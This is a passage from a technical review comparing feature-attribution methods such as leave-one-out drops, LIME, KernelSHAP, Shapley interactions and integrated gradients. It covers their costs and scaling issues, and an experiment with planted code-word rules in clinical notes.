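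Each difference is a confidence drop for feature i, measured after a random group of other features has already gone. The average of these differences is right in expectation, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. To keep the error below e, the analyst needs about

m = Z²σ² / e²

samples per feature, where σ² is the variance of the differences and Z depends on how often the analyst wants to stay within the limit (2.58 for 99% of the time). The variance cannot exceed 1. In that worst case, an error below 0.01 takes approximately 65,000 samples per feature, no matter how many features there are. Each sample costs two queries. Halving the error quadruples the bill.

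Real models usually take less computation to explain. Across 23 data sets and eight types of model, the largest variance that Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured for any feature was 0.44, and about a thousand samples per feature gave fairly small errors in their tests. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but one model needed more than an hour per prediction on a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features. The models that had learned least were the quickest to explain, because their output hardly varied.

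### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP replace the average over orders with a regression. Both query the model on a sample of coalitions and fit an additive approximation,

v(z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The fitted coefficients φ₁ to φ_M are the scores. The main difference between the methods is how much each coalition counts in the fit. In the versions that Delaunay tested, a coalition that keeps k of M features has these weights:

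- LIME: exp(−D²/σ²), where D = 1 − √(k/M) is the cosine distance from the full input and σ is a width that the analyst chooses
- KernelSHAP: (M − 1) / [C(M,k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M,k) is the number of coalitions of that size

For ten features and a LIME width of 0.25, the weights come out as follows.

| Features kept | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.0014 |
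| 1 of 10 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |

LIME gives the most weight to nearly full inputs, while KernelSHAP gives nearly empty and nearly full inputs equal weight. KernelSHAP's weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full inputs, so in practice the fit must match the model exactly at both. When the fit includes every subset of features, these weights make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values. LIME's coefficients can't be interpreted this way, and the version here also includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks large coefficients.

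The width can decide whether LIME detects redundancy at all. Under "a or b", the prediction fails only when both features are missing. If the empty input counts as being at distance 1, a width of 0.25 gives it a weight of about one ten-millionth, so both scores are practically zero, just like the leave-one-out scores. With a very large width, all four coalitions count equally and each feature gets 0.48. (Both figures leave out the ridge penalty.)

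Sampling adds error here too. Delaunay allowed 512 coalitions per explanation, which covers every coalition for texts of up to nine words but only one in 2,048 for a text of 20 words. On ten inputs, he compared each method's word rankings from smaller samples with its rankings from 1,024 coalitions. For questions with several possible answers, the rank correlation for KernelSHAP was 0.67 with 128 coalitions and 0.84 with 512, and for LIME it was 0.62 and 0.79. The 1,024-coalition runs were also samples, so agreement with the exact Shapley values could be lower.

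ContextCite also fits a linear regression over coalitions, here sets of source sentences, to explain a language model's response. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response has a probability of 0.98 with either or both of them and 0.02 with neither. Both leave-one-out scores are zero, but a regression that weights all four combinations equally gives each sentence 3.89, half of the total change in log-odds. Regression can also need far fewer queries for long sources. Leave-one-out needs 501 queries for 500 sentences, but if only a few sentences matter, a regression that favours coefficients of zero can find them with far fewer.

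### Interactions between features

The Shapley values of a and b are 0.48 under both rules, so they reveal that the features matter but not whether the model needs one of them or both. The difference shows up in the pairwise interaction:

I(a,b) = v({a,b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

The interaction is −0.96 under "a or b" and +0.96 under "a and b". A negative interaction means the two features together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and a positive one means they add more.

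With more than two features, the interaction also depends on what else is in the input. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give the general formula, a discrete derivative. For any set T of other features that stay in the input, it is

v(T ∪ {a,b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T).

The interaction between two features can depend strongly on T. For example, if any one of three words is enough for the prediction, the interaction between two of them is strongly negative when the third is absent and zero when it is present. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages over all sets T, much as the Shapley value does for single features.

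The interaction also depends on whether it is computed in probabilities or log-odds. In the running example, the interaction in probabilities is 0.999 − 0.982 − 0.982 + 0.731, or −0.234, so a and b look redundant. In log-odds it is 7 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 0, because each feature adds 3 regardless of the other. The negative interaction comes entirely from saturation. Under "a or b", by contrast, the interaction is −7.78 in log-odds. An analyst who finds a negative interaction in probabilities should therefore compute it in log-odds too before concluding that either feature is enough on its own.

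### A test with planted rules

It is hard to tell which scores are right for most real predictions because nobody knows the true rule. Delaunay therefore planted known rules. He took routine clinical notes, such as one about a minor sunburn, inserted odd code words like "saffron" or "velvet", and added to the question an instruction to classify the case as immediate if the note mentions the code word. He used 300 cases, 50 for each of six types of rule. A correct explanation should rank the code words highest.

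This test is fair only when the model follows the rule. The smallest model, Laya-421M, almost never did. The five models with at least 3 billion parameters followed it in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the question offered three answers or only true and false. Rules that required two code words were harder for some of them. Tev1-4B followed these rules 48% of the time when there were three answers, and always when there were two. Delaunay therefore explained only predictions where the model had followed the rule, using the first six for each model and type of rule. He left out the largest model, Clef-27B, to save time.

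The table gives the precision of four methods on five of the rule types. For example, if a note contains two code words, precision is the share of its two highest-scoring words that are code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
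| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One code word and a decoy | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The results closely match those for the two-feature models. All four methods work well when the rule requires every code word, but only the Shapley methods do when any one of several is enough. Leave-one-out still did much better on the two-word "or" rules than a random ranking, which scored 0.07. The drops were tiny because the probabilities were close to 1, but the code words often had the largest drops. LIME's poor result with three redundant words fits its weighting, which gives little weight to coalitions that lack all three words because they are usually far from the full note.

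The 82 explanations for two-word "or" rules come from only 15 different notes, because several models classified the same notes. Still, the Shapley methods' advantage on "or" rules was statistically significant across the 27 different notes with two or three redundant words.

Delaunay next tested whether pairwise interactions identify the type of rule. He took the five highest-scoring words from each explanation, queried all 32 of their combinations and looked for the right pairs with the right sign. On two-word "or" rules, the interaction index succeeded 88% of the time with probabilities and 98% with log-odds. On three-word "or" rules, it succeeded 83% and 96% of the time. Probabilities did better on "and" rules, with 100% against 91% for log-odds. Most combinations under "and" rules have probabilities near zero, where a trivial change from 0.001 to 0.004 is a difference of 1.4 in log-odds.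 A version that only removed pairs from otherwise complete inputs succeeded on 20% of the three-word "or" rules, presumably because the third word kept the prediction from changing.

Choosing a scale is circular, because the better scale depends on the type of rule the analyst is trying to identify. Delaunay gets around this by computing I(a,b) for the top two candidates, starting from an empty note. This takes four queries and gave the correct sign in 98 to 100% of cases on either scale. He tested it on the true code words, so the figure doesn't include mistakes in finding the candidates.

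Including the signs of interactions in an explanation also helped other models predict the explained model's answers. Delaunay gave four language models a note and an explanation, but not the planted rule, and asked them to predict the answers of the small model Tev1-0.8B on 55 altered notes. With Shapley values alone, Gemma4-31B was right 80% of the time and failed on all ten notes that contained only one of two required words. When the explanation also listed the signs of the interactions, it was right 98% of the time, including on all ten of those notes. Nimble-9B improved from 80% to 96%, while the other two models gained little or nothing.

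### Ordinary text

Planted rules are much tidier than the reasons behind most predictions, so Delaunay also explained 100 more natural inputs. These were 60 pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one follows from the other, and 40 synthetic triage notes. This took about 120,000 queries per model. He sent each question separately because asking two at once changed some answers, including 15% of Nimble-9B's answers to questions with several options.

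One of the triage notes is the stroke case from the discussion of saturation. These are its five highest-scoring words under each method:

| Rank | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes (0.008) | droop (0.061) | slurred (0.154) | droop (1.09) |
| 2 | droop (0.007) | slurred (0.052) | ambulance (0.146) | slurred (1.07) |
| 3 | glasses (0.005) | sudden (0.032) | sudden (0.128) | sudden (1.01) |
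| 4 | arrived (0.005) | speech (0.031) | emergency (0.124) | ambulance (0.89) |
| 5 | insistence (0.004) | ambulance (0.030) | droop (0.105) | emergency (0.83) |

Removing any single word lowers the predicted probability by less than 0.01, and leave-one-out ranks the mention of the patient's reading glasses above "slurred". The other methods pick out the symptoms. Delaunay writes that they rank the three main stroke words first, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on log-odds do. KernelSHAP on probabilities ranks "ambulance" second and "droop" fifth.

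Over all 100 inputs, the advantage of log-odds mostly disappeared. Delaunay compared the methods by comprehensiveness, the average fall in the prediction after removing the highest-scoring words. Both Shapley versions clearly beat leave-one-out. KernelSHAP on probabilities scored slightly higher for all six decision models when he measured the fall in probability, and the log-odds version scored about 1% higher when he measured it in log-odds. Neither difference was significant. On true-or-false questions about sentence pairs, where probabilities were less saturated, the log-odds version did noticeably worse for Tev1-0.8B (0.50 against 0.56), probably because near-zero probabilities had too much influence on the fit.

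On those same true-or-false questions, neither additive model described the classifier well. The median R², the share of variation in the coalitions' outputs that the fit explained, was 0.03 for probabilities and 0.33 for log-odds. Because the two models fit different quantities, these values don't show which scale is better. In both cases, the scores leave out most of how the words combine. When coalitions are sampled, a poor fit also makes the scores depend more on which coalitions were drawn.

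Leave-one-out did slightly better than KernelSHAP on one measure, the overlap between its top words and the planted medical indicators in the triage notes (0.55 against 0.48 on Tev1-0.8B's multiple-choice questions). It also takes far less compute than a full explanation with 512 coalitions, which took 13 to 54 seconds on the five faster models and 290 seconds on Nimble-9B.

### Objections to Shapley values

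Critics question both the axioms that single out the Shapley value as the only fair answer and the use of "fairness" here. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that dropping any one of symmetry, dummy and additivity allows other ways of dividing the total. Additivity is the hardest to justify, because it concerns sums of games, and it is unclear why an explanation of one prediction should respect such sums. They quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

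Additive scores work well for additive models. In a linear model with independent features, feature i gets βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what most people would expect. If a model instead multiplies independent features that all average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output. For inputs of 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature scores 33.3. This is defensible, because setting any feature to its average of zero would make the product zero, but the scores don't show that one input is far more extreme than the others.

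Scores can also depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst counts. Suppose c is an exact copy of b, and the method fills in removed features with values inferred from the remaining ones. Under "a and b", counting c as a feature changes the Shapley values from 0.48 each for a and b to 0.64 for a and 0.16 each for b and c. The model's predictions on real data don't change, but a now looks four times as important as b. Kumar and colleagues worry about this in fairness audits, where b could be a protected characteristic and c a harmless-looking column that always matches it. One proposed fix allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. If b causes c, c gets zero and the other two keep their original scores, but the analyst has to know the causal order.

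Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values do not match the explanations people want. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Lipton holds that people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the mutations get a third of the credit. Leave-one-out gives temperature 1 and each mutation 0, which matches the preference Lipton describes. Zero scores for redundant features are therefore correct when the goal is to find which features would change the prediction if removed alone, and a fault only when the goal is to find which features the prediction relies on.

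People also can't tell from Shapley values what to change. Suppose a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has the maximum score, 2, so any change in x would lower it. But the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2, and they might conclude that a higher x would help.

### Counterexamples in Boolean logic

A more radical criticism is that even exact Shapley values can credit the wrong features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes that a feature should get a value of zero if and only if it is irrelevant to the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.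 A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

One of their functions returns 1 when x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. At the input (0,0,1) it returns 0. Since x1 = 0 is enough to guarantee that output, x2 and x3 are irrelevant, but they still have nonzero Shapley values of −0.042 and 0.083, compared with −0.417 for x1. In another function, with four features, the only irrelevant feature has the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

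A relevant feature can also get a score of zero, which is the more worrying error for anyone who takes a zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Consider a function that returns x1 if x3 is 0, and x2 if x3 is 1. At (1,1,1), x3 is relevant because x2 and x3 together guarantee the answer and neither does alone. If only x1 is known, learning that x3 = 1 lowers the probability of a 1 from 3/4 to 1/2, because x1 no longer affects the output. If only x2 is known, learning that x3 = 1 raises the probability from 3/4 to 1. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value of x3 is exactly zero. Removing x3 alone has no effect either, so leave-one-out also gives it a score of zero.

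Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features, but they do not establish how common these functions are in practice. Their lower bound guarantees the last problem for only 2 of the 256 Boolean functions of three features, although they describe their bounds as loose.

How damaging the examples are depends on what the scores are for. In the first function, x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely when x1 is unknown, and the Shapley value averages over cases like this by design. The score is therefore a reasonable summary of how the function behaves when inputs are missing, but a poor guide to which features guaranteed the output of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva object that researchers have long presented the values as measuring a feature's influence on the prediction itself. The cancelled effects of x3 are harder to justify, since the function relies on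 x3 whichever of these the scores are meant to describe.

### Changing the value function

Two of the critics have since concluded that the fault lies in v, not in Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) illustrates this with a small regression tree. The tree returns 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. At (1,1), x1 alone determines the output, but if v is the average output, x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has 0.25.

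They replace the average with a yes-or-no value function, where v(S) is 1 if keeping the features in S guarantees the same prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x1 now gets 1 and x2 gets 0. They prove that a feature's score under this function is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, which rules out all the counterexamples above. *The Explanation Game* (2025) builds its new scores on the same function.

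A coalition guarantees a prediction only if the prediction holds for every possible value of the missing features, and a few thousand queries cannot check them all for a large model. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute even for some classes of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. The function also discards the probabilities, so a coalition that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases counts the same as one that never does.

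As a compromise that needs less computation, they let v(S) be the probability that the prediction stays the same, which existing SHAP software can estimate with almost no extra work. On six small decision trees from earlier papers on the problem, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the new version never did. But for a model that outputs only 0 or 1, this function is effectively the same as the old one, so the Boolean counterexamples remain.

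Neither change distinguishes "a or b" from "a and b". With the yes-or-no function, a and b get 0.5 each under both rules. This follows from a theorem in Létoffé and colleagues' paper, which shows that counting the sets that guarantee a prediction gives the same Shapley values as counting the sets that can overturn it. Under "a or b", either feature guarantees the prediction and only changing both can overturn it. The reverse holds under "a and b". To find out which rule a model follows, the analyst still has to compare the effects of removing the features separately and together.

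## How confidence drops compare with gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when a feature begins to change. A confidence drop measures how far the output has moved once the feature is gone. For an output f and a feature x_i, the gradient is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, the limit of

[f(x with x_i raised by h) − f(x)] / h

as h shrinks to zero. This is a slope, so it has to be multiplied by a distance before it can be compared with a drop. If r_i is the replacement value, the comparable quantity is (x_i − r_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. When r_i is zero, researchers call this gradient times input.

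*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. A person invests x₁ = $100,000 in the first and x₂ = $1,000 in the second, and their capital in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Setting each investment to zero lowers the final capital by $105,000 and $10,000 respectively, which correctly shows that the first contributes more to the total.

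Gradients have been used to explain single predictions for about as long as confidence drops have. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed using the gradient of the class probability. They preferred it to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's removal method because it suits continuous features and covers changes in any direction, including changes to several features at once. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, from counts of 142 molecular substructures, then averaged the gradients over 4,512 other compounds to rank the substructures. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to prevent them had a mean rank of 138. The gradients for single compounds also showed that epoxides usually raised the predicted risk but did not in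 steroids, an exception chemists already knew about.

No molecule can contain a hundredth of an epoxide group, though. The gradient is the slope of the model's output at the current count, so using it to estimate the effect of adding or removing a whole group assumes that the slope stays roughly the same between the two counts.

### When the two agree

That assumption holds exactly for a linear output. If f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M, the gradient for feature i is w_i, and replacing x_i with r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), which is the gradient times the distance. The log-odds in the running example, 1 + 3a + 3b, are linear, so the gradient for a and the drop from removing a are both 3.

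When removing a feature means setting it to zero, the drop equals the gradient times the feature's value if the output is linear in that feature, even if the model is not linear in all its features together. For example, if f = ab and a = b = 1, the gradient for each feature is 1, and removing either one lowers the output by 1.

For other outputs, a Taylor expansion gives the difference. Write d for x_i − r_i, and f′, f″ and f‴ for the successive derivatives with respect to feature i at the full input. Then, for a smooth enough function,

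drop_i = f′d − f″d²/2 + f‴d³/6 − …

The gradient supplies only the first-order term in the Taylor expansion of a confidence drop. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves the same result by expanding from the opposite endpoint. It shows that the drop from removing one feature includes every term that involves only that feature, while gradient times input includes only the first-order term.

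The later terms can account for most of the drop. For the probability in the running example, the gradient for a is 0.0027, while the drop is 0.0171. Adding the curvature term brings the estimate to 0.0068, and adding the next term brings it to 0.0109. The gradient at the full input underestimates the drop here because the curve gets steeper as a decreases.

Removing two features together adds a term for their interaction. To second order, the joint drop of a and b is

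f_a d_a + f_b d_b − f_aa d_a²/2 − f_bb d_b²/2 − f_ab d_a d_b,

where the subscripts mark the derivatives. Everything except the last term also appears in the two separate drops. The mixed derivative f_ab therefore gives a local estimate of the pairwise interaction, but it can be as far off as the gradient. In the running example it is −0.008, against an actual interaction of −0.234.

### Why gradients vanish at high confidence

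With two classes, differentiating the logistic function p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) gives

dp/dz = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z))² = p(1 − p),

because exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)) is 1 − p. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_i.

The factor p(1 − p) has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. In the running example, the factor is 0.00091 and feature a has a slope of 3 in log-odds, so the gradient is 3 × 0.00091, or about 0.0027.

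For softmax, the derivative of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), and with respect to another logit z_i it is −p_c p_i. Together they give

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · [∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_i ∂z_i/∂x].

The sum runs over all classes, including c, and is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the probabilities. As p_c approaches 1, this average approaches the gradient of z_c, so the bracket approaches zero. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probability gradient is 0.223 for a feature that raises only the top logit, at a rate of 1, and −0.163 for a feature that raises only the second logit at the same rate.

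Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the p_c in front but leaves the bracket, so the gradient still vanishes. Taking the log-odds removes both. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same contrast for the influence of training examples rather than input features. The gradient of the usual training loss, −ln p, shrinks with 1 − p, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays away from zero.

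For a single input, the shrinking scales every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of features is the same for probability, log probability and log-odds. The shrinking causes problems when an analyst compares gradients between inputs, averages them over several inputs or stores them with too few digits.

A gradient can also be zero for reasons that changing the scale won't fix. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but replacing x with 0 lowers the output by 1. Baehrens and colleagues describe a class that forms the middle of three clusters along one feature. The class probability peaks at the centre of that cluster, so the gradient there is zero even though that feature alone decides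 the class. They suggest using second derivatives there. These identify the feature that matters but not a preferred direction, and they also fail if the function is completely flat.

Conversely, a confidence drop can be zero where the gradient is large. If p = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πx), the probability is 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so removing the feature by changing x from 1 to 0 gives a drop of zero, even though the gradient at x = 1 is −1.26.

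### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a path. The analyst picks a baseline r, an input that stands for the absence of every feature, and moves in a straight line from r to x. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα,

where α is the fraction of the way travelled. For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change.

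The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), a property that the 2017 paper calls completeness and that is equivalent to the Shapley value's efficiency axiom. This also provides a check on the arithmetic, since software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. In the running example, using five steps and taking the gradient at the end of each gives a and b scores of 0.081 each. The total is 0.162 instead of 0.268, so five steps are too few.

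Ancona and colleagues point out that the confidence drop from removing one feature equals the average of its gradient as that feature alone moves from its replacement value to its actual value. The measures of feature a in the running example therefore differ mainly in where they take the gradient. For the gradients, a and b can take any value between 0 and 1.

| Measure for feature a | How it is obtained | Value |
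|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at a = b = 1 | 0.0027 |
| Confidence drop | average slope as a goes from 0 to 1 and b stays at 1 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | average slope as a and b go from 0 to 1 together | 0.134 |
| Shapley value | average of the drops with b present and with b absent | 0.134 |
| Log-odds drop | 7 − 4 | 3 |

Saturation keeps both the gradient and the confidence drop small. Only integrated gradients and the Shapley value include the steep part of the curve, where both features are partly or wholly absent.

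Those two methods agree here because of symmetry. Both divide the same total, 0.268, and both give equal scores to features that play identical roles, so each feature gets half.

Changing the model to z = 1 + 4a + 2b breaks the symmetry but leaves the total unchanged. Integrated gradients now give a 0.179 and b 0.089, a ratio of two to one, because the slope for a is twice the slope for b at every point on the path. The Shapley values, 0.154 and 0.114, are closer together because the feature added first gets credit for most of the rise in probability, and b is added first in half of the orders.

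In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a cube. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over routes along the edges. If the function is smooth, splitting every feature into smaller and smaller steps and computing Shapley values for the steps gives results that approach integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, the diagonal passes through darker versions of the photograph, while the routes along the edges pass through versions with some pixels blacked out.

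*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods agree for every differentiable additive model and for plain products of features. But for x₁x₂², with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), integrated gradients assign a third of the change to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, while Shapley assigns half to each. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) traces this difference to interaction terms, which integrated gradients divide in proportion to the features' exponents and Shapley divides equally among the features involved. The differences were modest in Feng and colleagues' simulations with neural networks.

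Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give very different answers. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1,3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. This seems right, because x₁ limits the result, but setting either number to zero would make the result zero. Their 2017 paper also argued from axioms that integrated gradients are the canonical choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and provides other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy.

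### Single features and groups

Ancona and colleagues also asked how well each method's scores predict the effect of removing several features at once. Their test, Sensitivity-n, requires the scores of any n features to add up to the drop from removing them together. Leave-one-out scores always pass when n is 1, and integrated gradients always pass when n is the total number of features. They proved that leave-one-out, integrated gradients, gradient times input and two related methods pass for every n only if the model is linear, in which case all five give the same scores.

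For other models, the methods were compared by the correlation between the summed scores of a group of features and the actual drop when that group was removed, using 100 random groups of each size per input. Leave-one-out did best for the smallest groups and got steadily worse as groups grew. In one image of a handwritten zero, deleting pixels in the order of their leave-one-out scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The choice of method hardly mattered for a shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly.

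### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that gradient and removal methods each fit a linear model to the classifier around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit (the neighbourhood) and in whether the loss penalises a mismatch in outputs or in slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss compares |
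|---|---|---|
| Gradient | noise added to all features, shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | noise of a fixed size added to all features | slopes |
| C-LIME | noise of a fixed size added to all features | outputs |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | outputs |
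| LIME | groups removed, nearly full inputs count most | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | groups removed, with Shapley weights | outputs |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if the classifier is not linear, any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other. In an experiment illustrating this, they trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, explained 100 predictions and then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, the removal methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input performed best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad performed best. A test therefore favours methods built on the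 same kind of alteration that it uses.

Their practical advice is more debatable, because it assumes that the reader wants to know about slopes. They hold that a good method should recover the classifier when the classifier is linear. For continuous data they recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, which return the weights w_i. Occlusion and integrated gradients return w_i x_i, so they don't meet this criterion. But in the investment example, w_i x_i correctly measures how much each investment contributed.

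*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that local post-hoc explanations reveal little about a classifier unless something is already known about how simple or stable it is. This limit applies to every row of the table. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and a drop gives the output at one more. Without further assumptions, the classifier's output could vary in almost any way between those points.

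### Before or after the softmax

A gradient can be computed for either a classifier's logit or its probability. Logits are the more common choice, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives vanishing gradients as a reason to explain a language model's logits instead of its probabilities.

The argument against logits is that adding the same function of the input to all of them changes their gradients without changing any prediction. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) ask why logit gradients nevertheless tend to produce sensible-looking maps. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The maps improved when they trained networks to strengthen this property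 and got worse when they trained networks to weaken it. If they are right, a clear outline of a dog in such a map may reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look, and not why it preferred "dog" to "wolf".

Experiments conflict on whether gradient methods work better with probabilities or logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of integrated gradients on three datasets with three classifiers each, and switching from probabilities to logits lowered its faithfulness score in all nine settings. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that logits worked better for methods that integrate gradients, and that neither was consistently better for methods that use plain gradients. The two studies use different measures, and neither result clearly outweighs the other.

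Part of the difficulty with logits is that gradients late in the path can contribute large scores after the logit has made most of its change. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, explained the logits of image classifiers for 2,500 photographs. For Inception-v3, the logit made 90% of its total change in the first 28% of the path, on average. Yet the rest of the path contributed scores about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part, with positive and negative values that mostly cancelled out in the total. Leaving it out made the scores more faithful and less sensitive to noise. Using probabilities suppresses the scores from that part when the probability p is close to 1, because of the factor p(1 − p), but not when p levels off at a middling value.

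*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how prompt tokens rank when the same predicted token is scored by its logit, log probability or probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability. At a single input, the plain gradients of log probability and probability differ only by a positive factor, so they must rank tokens identically and cannot produce the 0.47. Averaging gradients over a path could produce it, because the factor varies from point to point.

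*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* recommends using probabilities in general, but logits for methods that take the gradient only at the input, because these methods work poorly when that gradient vanishes. Log-odds are a better choice than logits for these methods, because their gradient doesn't vanish at high confidence and isn't affected by changes that shift all the logits equally.

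### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Cost for M features | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | internals | one forward and one backward pass | Which small change would move the output fastest? |
| Integrated gradients | internals | 20 to 300 gradient computations | How does the change from the baseline divide among the features? |
| Leave-one-out drop | probabilities | M + 1 queries | What happens if this feature goes and the rest stay? |
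| Shapley value | probabilities | 2^M queries, or a sample | How much does this feature add on average, over all orders? |

The difference in computation is largest for images. To score each pixel of a 100-by-100 image, leave-one-out needs 10,001 queries, and a Shapley estimate needs about as many for every feature order it samples. The plain gradient is also the only one of the four methods that needs no replacement value or baseline.

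Someone with only query access can approximate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. This takes M + 1 queries, like leave-one-out, but it needs much more precise outputs. In the running example, lowering a by 0.01 changes the probability by less than 0.00003, so a service that rounds to three decimals would usually show no change.

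Gradients also require a model whose output varies smoothly with its inputs. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Feng and colleagues, who work on credit models at a bank, recommend Shapley values with a fixed baseline for tabular data because tree models are common for such data.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient has one value for each number. The analyst has to combine these values into one score per token, usually by multiplying each by the difference between the token's number and the matching number in a baseline embedding, then adding up the results. Even then, the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the embedding of "slurred", which produce embeddings that match no word, whereas deleting "slurred" leaves a sentence that someone could have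 written.

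## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

An analyst has to replace a removed feature with something, except when deleting words from a text. The choice of replacement can change the feature's score from zero to nearly the largest possible value.

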